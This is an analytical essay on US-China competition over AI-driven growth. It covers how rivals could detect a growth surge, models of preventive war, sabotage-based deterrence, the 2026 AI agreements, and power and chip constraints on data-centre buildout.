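The most worrying change might leave no public sign. Winter-Levy points out that fleets of sensors and interceptors would be visible, but better software for analysing intelligence a country already collects would not. A rival might not know that its hidden forces had become easier to find, so it would have no particular reason to move them or build more decoys.

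## What rivals would see and when they could act

People often argue that rivals would see AI-driven growth coming, since no government can hide thousands of new factories. A rival with years of notice can copy the leader, find allies or negotiate, while one that notices late may have to choose between force and surrender.

### The signs of a growth surge

Construction would probably give the first public evidence. Commercial satellites photograph nearly all of the Earth's land every day, and a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power turns almost all of it into heat, which infrared sensors can detect.

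| Sign | Where a rival finds it | Usual delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data centres, factories and power plants | Satellite images | Days or weeks | What happens inside |
| Imports of chips, machine tools and minerals | Customs figures, including those of trading partners | One or two months | Anything the leader makes at home |
| Company revenue and investment | Quarterly reports | One or two months after the quarter | Private companies, and AI that a company keeps for its own use |
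| GDP | National statistics | About a month after the quarter, with years of revisions | Fast growth in sectors that are still small |
| Robot output | Industry surveys | Most of a year after the year ends | Robots that factories build for themselves |

The delays matter more when growth is fast. The first US estimate of GDP describes output from about two and a half months earlier, on average. If the economy doubled every year, it would be 16 percent larger than the estimate by the time the figure came out. If it doubled every month, it would be more than five times as large. Annual robot figures have a longer delay, so with yearly doubling, production would have more than doubled by the time they were published.

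Research inside AI companies is much easier to hide. A data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are used to serve customers or to develop the next model, and a company can switch between the two without building anything. Counting chips would also have missed DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the best American models with far less computing power. The companies that found the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 could have kept them secret.

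Spies might fill some of these gaps. Delaney expects China to follow American AI projects closely, since he doubts that their security is good enough to stop it. But he says influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. So even with accurate reports of American progress, they might misjudge where it was heading.

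### Is the warning any use?

Under the formula for runaway growth, the number of years until output becomes infinite is one divided by the current growth rate. This gives a simple estimate of how long a rival would have to act: 33 years at 3 percent annual growth, 6.7 years at 15 percent and 3.3 years at 30 percent. No real economy would follow the curve to the end, but the rule shows how quickly a rival's time would shrink as growth sped up. In the earlier example of a leader and an isolated follower, a rival that waited for explosive growth to show up in the statistics would have acted too late, because the leader already produced 88 percent of their combined output when its growth reached 30 percent.

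Weapons projects don't always surprise rivals either. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Soviet spies later supplied the details. An AI company might give itself away in a similar way if it kept building data centres but stopped selling its best models.

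Growth therefore seems to give more warning than a weapon, but the warning is harder to interpret. A new power plant could serve a harmless boom, a bid for dominance, or both. Rivals would also get better warning of a bid to dominate by size than of Aschenbrenner's route through science and weapons, in which secret research comes first and factories appear only when there is something new to build.

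Officials might struggle to interpret even good evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants played out the American response to an AGI crisis. The participants wanted a quick way to judge whether a rival's AGI would give the rival a lasting lead, but none exists.

Sarah Kreps argues in a collection with colleagues that this uncertainty is the main danger. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer than a slow one, because governments would spend less time guessing. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a government that feared theft or sabotage would have good reason to avoid it.

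### Why a declining country might attack

War destroys things that both sides would like to keep, so there is usually some bargain that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that a rising country may sincerely promise to leave its neighbour alone, but nobody can make it keep the promise once it is strong enough. The neighbour may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and they call a war that starts for this reason a preventive war.

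*AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies the idea to AI. Governments mostly keep their promises today because others can punish them if they don't. A country that got far enough ahead would no longer have to worry about punishment, and its rivals could foresee this.

Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the speed of a shift in power is crucial to whether the declining country goes to war. In a simplified version of his argument, two countries divide something worth 1 every year, and whoever wins a war gets all of it from then on. The declining country would win with probability q₀ if it fought now and q₁ if it fought next year. A war reduces its payoff by c a year, and δ is the weight it gives next year's payoff relative to this year's.

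If it fights now, it can expect q₀ − c a year. If it waits, the best the rising country can do is to hand over everything this year. After that, the rising country will offer only what its rival could get by fighting, which is q₁ − c. The declining country therefore attacks if

q₀ − c > (1 − δ) + δ(q₁ − c)

which rearranges to

δ(q₀ − q₁) > (1 − δ)(1 − q₀ + c)

The left side of the condition is what the declining country loses by waiting, and the right side is the most a concession today can add to what it would get from war. Suppose δ is 0.9, c is 0.1, and the country's chance of winning falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. The table gives both sides for the first step of the fall.

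| How the chance of winning falls | Loss from waiting | Best concession | Attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one year | 0.27 | 0.07 | Yes |
| In ten yearly steps | 0.027 | 0.07 | No |
| In ten monthly steps | 0.030 | 0.006 | Yes |
| In ten yearly steps, while what they divide grows by 8% a year | 0.029 | 0.020 | Yes |

In the second row, the best concession only gets larger in later steps, so the country never attacks. But the third row shows that dividing the change into small steps doesn't help if the steps come quickly, because a month's worth of concessions is too little to make up for a permanent loss. With these numbers, a fall of 30 percentage points leads to war if it takes less than about four years. Many forecasts of AI-driven growth imply a fall that fast.

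Growth by itself can also make war more likely, as the last row shows. When the future is much richer than the present, a concession today is worth less compared with what the declining country stands to lose. This assumes that the winner of a war would inherit the growth. If the fighting would wreck the chip plants, the declining country has less to gain from starting a war.

A high enough cost of war can remove the reason to attack. A country that kept everything for one year and then lost it all would get 0.1 on the same scale. In the one-year case, it should therefore not attack if c is above 0.3, because q₀ − c would be less than 0.1. (The rearranged formula doesn't apply here, because the country would rather give up next year than fight.) A nuclear war would cost far more than 0.3, so the model gives a much better reason for sabotage, or for attacking a country without nuclear weapons,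 than for open war between the United States and China.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself is doubtful about preventive war over AI because he expects secure nuclear arsenals to keep deterring invasion. If he is right, q barely falls, and neither a desperate race nor a preventive attack makes sense. Karl Mueller, another contributor, warns that leaders will act on their beliefs about AI, true or not. A government that wrongly expected its nuclear deterrent to fail next year would be as tempted to race or attack as one that was right.

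### Germany's fear of Russia

The best-known example of such fear is Germany's before the First World War. German war plans counted on slow Russian mobilisation, but Russia's economy was growing quickly and French loans were paying for railways that would bring its troops to the German border sooner. In 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by about 40 percent by 1917. According to Gottlieb von Jagow, Germany's foreign secretary, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that spring that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then.

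This growth happened in the open. German officers could count the railway lines and regiments, and what they saw made them more afraid. Early warning gives a government time to negotiate or to plan an attack.

Historians disagree about how much the fear mattered. Jagow wrote his account only after the war. Another important source, the diary of the chancellor's adviser Kurt Riezler, describes a chancellor deeply worried by Russia's growth, but some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote the entries for July 1914. Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted expansion and used the Russian danger to justify it. Christopher Clark holds several governments responsible for the war. Germany had also passed up a much better opportunity for war in 1905, when Russia had just lost to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. Moltke's forecast was also wrong. The Russian state had collapsed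 by 1917, though largely because of the war.

### What a rival could do, and until when

A rival that noticed a surge would have several choices, and most of them work only for a limited time.

| Response | What it requires | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Access to the leader's products, publications or secrets | When the leader stops selling and publishing, or each copy is obsolete before it is ready |
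| Catching up | Chips, power and researchers of its own | When the leader adds more each year than the rival can |
| Denying inputs | Control of something the leader can't make | When the leader has a stockpile or a substitute |
| Counter-alliance | Partners who together outweigh the leader | When the leader produces more than all of them |
| Sabotage | Data centres or software it can reach | When the leader has dispersed and protected them |
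| Force | A war it could survive | From the start against a secure nuclear power; otherwise when the leader's new weapons enter service |
| A negotiated share | Something the leader still wants or fears | When the leader no longer needs its consent |

Rivals may have little time to form an alliance. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of world output and its economy doubles in size relative to the rest of the world's each year. It would be larger than all other economies combined after 19 months. If it outgrew them by 30 percent a year instead, this would take just over four years. In that time, the other countries would have to agree on a common policy, even though each of them could profit by trading with the leader.

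A supplier may be able to deny the leader inputs for longer if it controls something that takes years to replace, as China does with rare earths. In RAND's simulations, though, even strong denial rarely stopped a lead that came from an intelligence explosion. Sabotage can destroy chips, but the leader's researchers would still have the knowledge they had gained.

The cheap and peaceful responses therefore work best early, when the evidence is weakest. A government has to adopt them before it can be sure they are needed, when its allies and its own companies will also be hardest to convince.

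A negotiated share would in principle be better for both sides than any kind of attack. But if the leader only promises money, it could later stop paying. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that a deal should share power as well as benefits, partly because many people and institutions want power for its own sake. For example, the rival might keep control of part of the chip supply or host some of the leader's data centres, so that it could still do some harm if the leader broke the agreement. Such a deal would slow the fall in q in Powell's condition.

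Delaney mentions a more unusual commitment, in which the United States would instruct its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build an AI without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict constraint. China would also need a way to check that the systems had these instructions.

Any agreement about AI would be hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that civilian and military AI often work identically, so inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems distinguishable from civilian ones, for instance by requiring separate hardware. This would make weapons easier to monitor, but it would do little about dominance through growth, because that growth would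 come mostly from civilian AI.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not wait for such an agreement. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence before it succeeds, and they think the threat of sabotage could deter such bids. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from quietly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre.

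Delaney breaks the argument into three steps that must all hold, with the United States in the lead. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone got superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe.

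The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr summarises their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is also too poor to justify a war, and no obvious threshold marks when to attack. A country might even reach superintelligence before the attack came and then be able to prevent it. Both sides would watch each other in near-paranoia, in what the three call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

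Some of these objections are stronger than others. An attacker that only wanted a delay would not have to hit every site. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that protecting it would take time, during which China could catch up. He also thinks a threshold can deter even if it is unclear. There is no written rule for exactly when a NATO country would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but Russian pilots are still more careful than they would be if nobody ever fired. An attacker could also begin with small cyberattacks to show it was serious.

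The problem of poor intelligence is harder to answer, because the most important research is the easiest to hide. MAIM also gives the leader odd incentives. Delaney points out that a government that wanted MAIM to work would build its data centres in remote places and deliberately leave their cybersecurity imperfect, so that rivals could look inside and interfere without missiles. No American government seems likely to accept that, especially as the same security gaps would let spies steal the models.

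Mazarr's most basic objection is that MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence held because neither side could gain from doing so. Growth makes this worse, because a successful attack on the leader would reduce its lead and give it strong reason to retaliate against its rival's data centres.

### Riding out the race

Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. In this model, economic growth is highest when both cooperate, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whether or not the other sabotages it.

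As a made-up example, suppose two countries each get 3 points if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage gains a country one point whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 1 instead of 3. Now suppose each country's sabotage also raises the risk of a disaster enough to lower both countries' expected payoffs by 2. A country that sabotages then loses more than it gains, so both prefer to cooperate.

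Root finds a similar change when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, which could lead the two countries to cooperate to stop dangerous AI from spreading. His other additions, including decisive new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, all make the rivalry less stable. Repeated play often helps cooperation because a player can punish cheating in the next round, but that threat is weak if one round might settle the contest permanently.

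Another approach is to make attacks less useful. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States protect its AI industry against disruption and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race unfolds and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A country that could count on surviving while a few years behind would have less reason to attack, because its prospects would worsen more slowly. But the strategy offers less against a rival that outgrows the United States without using force.

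Mazarr goes further towards reassurance, proposing that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Washington would back the promise with better intelligence, enough investment to stay close to the frontier, and a broad effort to make society more resilient. He accepts that promises alone won't create much trust. His main assumption is that superintelligence will arrive gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that no single step gives either side complete dominance.

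If he is right about that, Powell's condition suggests there would be little reason for preventive war. If he is wrong, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered. There is also some tension in his plan between protecting data centres and reassuring the other side. Hiding and dispersing them would protect them, but the other side would know less about what they were being used for. Protecting them openly would fit better with reassurance.

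### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December. The first two meetings produced agreements that included better communication about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

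The most concrete steps came in September, when the US and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI-related incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The White House calls it a "super intelligence" dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

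Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Before the trip, he had said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

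These agreements could prevent some dangerous mistakes. If a large American data centre failed without explanation, officials could ask Beijing about the failure before deciding that China had attacked it. But none of the announced terms limits how fast either country may grow, requires either to reveal secret research, or gives one a share of the other's gains.

The United States and China are still competing on growth. The US Commerce Department announced its new limits on chips and overseas data centres three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told reporters that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, ruled out any move towards global governance. *‘Always under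 human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, by China's account, Xi told Trump they could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

Mazarr finds little sign that either side expects a sudden strategic defeat. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. That view would be harder to hold if Chinese models fell further behind.

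## Electricity, permits and data centres as strategy

Much of the competition between the United States and China now consists of building data centres and the infrastructure to power them. An AI worker needs a share of a chip, and the chip needs electricity, so the supply of both limits how many AI workers a country can use. If growth decides which country dominates, a county's vote on a building permit or the route of a transmission line matters to national strategy.

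A power plant generates the electricity, the grid carries it to a data centre, and the data centre feeds it to cooled racks of chips. The chips run AI systems whose work adds to output, and some of the income can pay for more chips and power, as in the hardware loop of Sytsma's model. The scarcest link limits the whole chain. Suppose a country has electric power P for AI and owns N chips, each of which needs power p and provides computing power c. Then

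computing in use = c × min(P/p, N)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in brackets. With one gigawatt of power and chips that need 1.5 kilowatts each, a country can run about 670,000 chips. If it owns a million, buying more is pointless until it has more power. If it owns only 100,000, a new power station adds nothing.

### Aschenbrenner's hundred gigawatts

Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the scarcest input. In 2024, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, projected the size of the largest cluster, or group of linked chips, that a company would use to train AI. It measured size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

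| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

The 2030 cluster would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, more than a fifth of American electricity production, which had grown by barely 5 percent in a decade. Aschenbrenner thought natural gas could power it. He estimated that 40 rigs could drill the necessary 1,200 wells in less than a year and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. He expected turbines to be harder to get, but he called the barriers to building in America "entirely self-made", meaning climate commitments and slow permitting. He wrote in Situational Awareness that China had built about as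 much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, so it could probably outbuild America on the largest clusters.

His figure for 2026 was close. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to estimates in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). Spending has exceeded his forecast of $500 billion for 2026. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and it expects this to rise by another 75 percent in 2026, though some of that money is not spent on AI.

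The last row of the table looks out of reach. In November 2026 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). Aschenbrenner's single cluster would use almost as much. The 93 largest AI sites in the IEA's report have a projected combined capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that American electricity demand will grow by close to 2 percent a year to 2030. Over five years that would add about 440 TWh for all purposes, half of what the cluster would need.

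Gas has helped, though more slowly than he hoped. Fortune (2025) reports that the owners of Homer City, a coal plant in Pennsylvania, are turning it into a gas plant of up to 4.5 gigawatts for a data centre campus. But the IEA expects gas plants at data centres to supply only 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, which faster permits can't fix. A site that makes its own power must also build 30 to 70 percent more capacity than it needs, to stay reliable.

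### Short of power in America, short of chips in China

China still adds power far faster than the United States. Anthropic reported in 2025 that China had connected more than 400 gigawatts in the previous year, compared with several dozen in the United States. Most of the Chinese additions were solar and wind, which produce at full power only part of the time. Even at a quarter of capacity, one year's additions would supply 100 gigawatts on average.

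Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 started operating nearly five years after its developer first requested a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008. At the end of 2024, projects waiting to connect totalled almost twice the country's installed capacity, according to The Daily Star's *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings*, although developers abandon most such projects.

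AI companies pay a great deal to get electricity sooner. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* describes how xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented portable gas generators for its Memphis site, though their electricity costs much more per unit than a large power station's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so each month of delay costs nearly $1 billion per gigawatt.

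Chinese companies, by contrast, use extra power to make up for weak chips. One Huawei system outperforms a comparable Nvidia system but uses four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Huawei still can't make enough chips. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell them abroad because Chinese demand exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). That month, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

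Electricity explains little of the gap between Colossus 2 and Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, with a margin of error from about 3 to 12 percent. Matching Colossus 2 would take 14 such sites. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, their computers would draw about 2.4 gigawatts, well under 1 percent of the generating capacity China added in 2024. But they would need about 1.5 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026.

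The Horinger site isn't evidence that China builds data centres unusually fast, either. Its first building began operating 20 months after land clearing started, and Epoch AI expects the whole site to reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. xAI set up its first 100,000 chips in four months, in an existing building.

Aschenbrenner was right about America's shortage of power. He also saw a reasonable chance that Chinese factories could make enough chips with older technology within a few years, but so far they haven't.

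Neither shortage is permanent. Washington could relieve China's chip shortage faster than Huawei can. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would have given it more computing power than its own factories could produce until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Besides power, America is short of the memory that AI chips need, which the IEA expects to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

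China could also pool the chips it has. In AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast *Why America Wins*, a single Chinese project has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power and a leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. The American project would then have at most twice the computing power of the Chinese one, although the United States as a whole has about five times as much as China.

### What a year's delay costs

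A rough calculation shows how far better chips can make up for late power. If a country's computing capacity grows by a factor of g each year, a delay of d years leaves it with only 1/g^d of what it had planned. Chips that are better by a factor of a cancel the delay if a = g^d, or

d = ln a / ln g

where "ln" is the natural logarithm. The improvement has to be in computing per watt. When power is scarce, a chip that does twice the work with twice the electricity gains nothing.

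The answer depends on which growth rate is relevant. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled each year, and the IEA reports that electricity use by AI data centres rose 50 percent in 2025.

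| What grows | Growth factor per year | Left after a one-year delay, compared with the plan | Delay that twice as much computing per watt cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total AI computing capacity | 3.3 | 30% | 7 months |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5 | 40% | 9 months |
| Power needs of leading supercomputers | 2 | 50% | 12 months |
| Electricity use of AI data centres | 1.5 | 67% | 21 months |

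The top two rows include improvements in chips, so they apply to a country whose whole programme runs a year late. The bottom two apply to a country that lacks only power, because its companies can install newer chips once the electricity arrives. In that case, a twofold chip advantage makes up for at least a year's delay in getting power.

The United States has a larger margin than this. It had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2025 and China had 15 percent, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If both were growing 3.3-fold a year and only America fell behind schedule, China would draw level after a delay of 16 months. If both were doubling each year, it would take a delay of 28 months. A constant one-year delay would leave American capacity below schedule by the same fraction every year, so China would keep gaining only if American delays kept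 getting longer.

### Plans in Washington and Beijing

The US government has mainly tried to speed up permits. The White House made infrastructure one of three pillars of *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and for the power plants and lines that serve them, and to offer federal land for these projects. Anthropic had proposed similar steps, partly because building on federal land would let developers avoid state and local zoning.

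However, the federal government doesn't control most of the process. Counties decide on zoning, state regulators approve most power plants, and utilities and grid operators run the connection queues. In November 2026, the IEA found that planned data centres in some of the main growth markets would need more power than those markets' current peak demand if all were built, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026).

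Changing the connection rules might help sooner than building new lines. More than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, batteries and large customers are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Better grid equipment and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term. For example, a data centre might connect early if it agreed to use less electricity when the grid was strained.

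In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' supercomputers, data and automated experiments into one platform for scientific research using AI. It aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, though progress towards that goal is hard to judge after one year. The mission fits Aschenbrenner's version of the growth-dominance view, in which research comes before mass production.

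The United States also leads "Pax Silica", a partnership on AI supply chains, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Its members include Japan, which makes chip equipment, and Qatar, which invests in data centres. But most of the computing power is in America. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. A European government that joined an alliance to outgrow China would have little computing power of its own if America later tried to outgrow its allies.

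The Chinese government plans more of the chain centrally. Its "East Data, West Computing" programme steers data centres from the crowded coast to inland regions with cheap power, including Inner Mongolia. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the programme aimed for 300 exaflops of national computing capacity in 2025, or 300 billion billion calculations a second.

In August 2025 China's cabinet issued the "AI Plus" directive, which aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* points out that the directive presents AI as a remedy for labour shortages and dangerous work. If the directive succeeds, China could get more output from each chip than the United States does, which would partly offset its chip shortage.

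### Neighbours, bills and elections

American voters may slow the buildout more than federal rules do. A former congressman argues in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* that the industry may need a trillion dollars or more from the public to modernise the grid, when 70 to 90 percent of people are sceptical of AI and AI companies are telling them that AI will take their jobs.

In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on electricity bills, which they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. The newsletter Transformer judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But local votes matter a great deal, because a county can refuse a site that the federal government wants. The newsletter Faster, Please! notes that some places have imposed moratoria on new data centres, and that lawsuits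 claim these moratoria are unconstitutional.

Data centres can raise or lower electricity bills. Suppose a grid costs $10 billion a year to run and sells 100 million megawatt-hours, so customers pay $100 for each. New data centres then buy another 10 million. If the grid had spare capacity and its costs barely changed, the average price would fall to about $91. If it needed new plants and lines that added $2 billion a year, the price would rise to about $109, unless regulators made the data centres pay for them. The IEA describes both effects and recommends charges that share the cost of upgrades fairly.

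Gas producers, utilities and makers of power equipment are expanding because of the buildout and have become strong political supporters of it, according to The Information.

### Data centres are not factories

Even a country that solved all these problems might not become an industrial power, because the factories its AI directs could be abroad, as in Davidson's German example. China already manufactures more than the United States.

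Data centres can also compete with factories for electricity. Situational Awareness raises the possibility that technology companies will start buying aluminium producers for their power contracts. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours, so the electricity for a 100-gigawatt cluster could make 58 million tonnes a year, most of the world's current output. The growth-dominance view implies that AI would make up for the lost aluminium production many times over by designing and running better factories, but only if the country also builds those factories.

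Governments can also build in the wrong place or too early. Racks in the Horinger district are only about 76 percent full, according to a figure Epoch AI uses. Developers of American data centres often request larger grid connections than they need at first, so utilities may build for demand that comes late or never. The IEA reports that the energy AI uses for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as agents can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Nobody can forecast the net effect on electricity demand with much confidence.

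Building transmission lines early is less risky than buying chips early. A line lasts for decades and can serve a steelworks if the data centre never opens, whereas a chip soon falls behind newer models. A government could prepare for fast growth, and limit its losses if that growth doesn't come, by expanding the grid now and leaving companies to buy chips when they need them.

A large buildout may also alarm rivals, because it can be seen from space. Cottier and Bye measured Horinger by identifying its cooling equipment in commercial satellite images, some of which showed the fans turning. Graylin objects that belief in a decisive advantage already leads Americans to treat AI development like a wartime mobilisation. A Chinese planner who saw Washington build on that scale while promising "dominance" might regard data centres that mostly serve paying customers as a threat.

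The IEA notes that data centres have already been targets in conflict zones. It also warns that some of their electrical equipment depends on materials and parts from a few producers, notably China. Beijing could slow American construction without attacking any data centres by refusing to sell those materials and parts.
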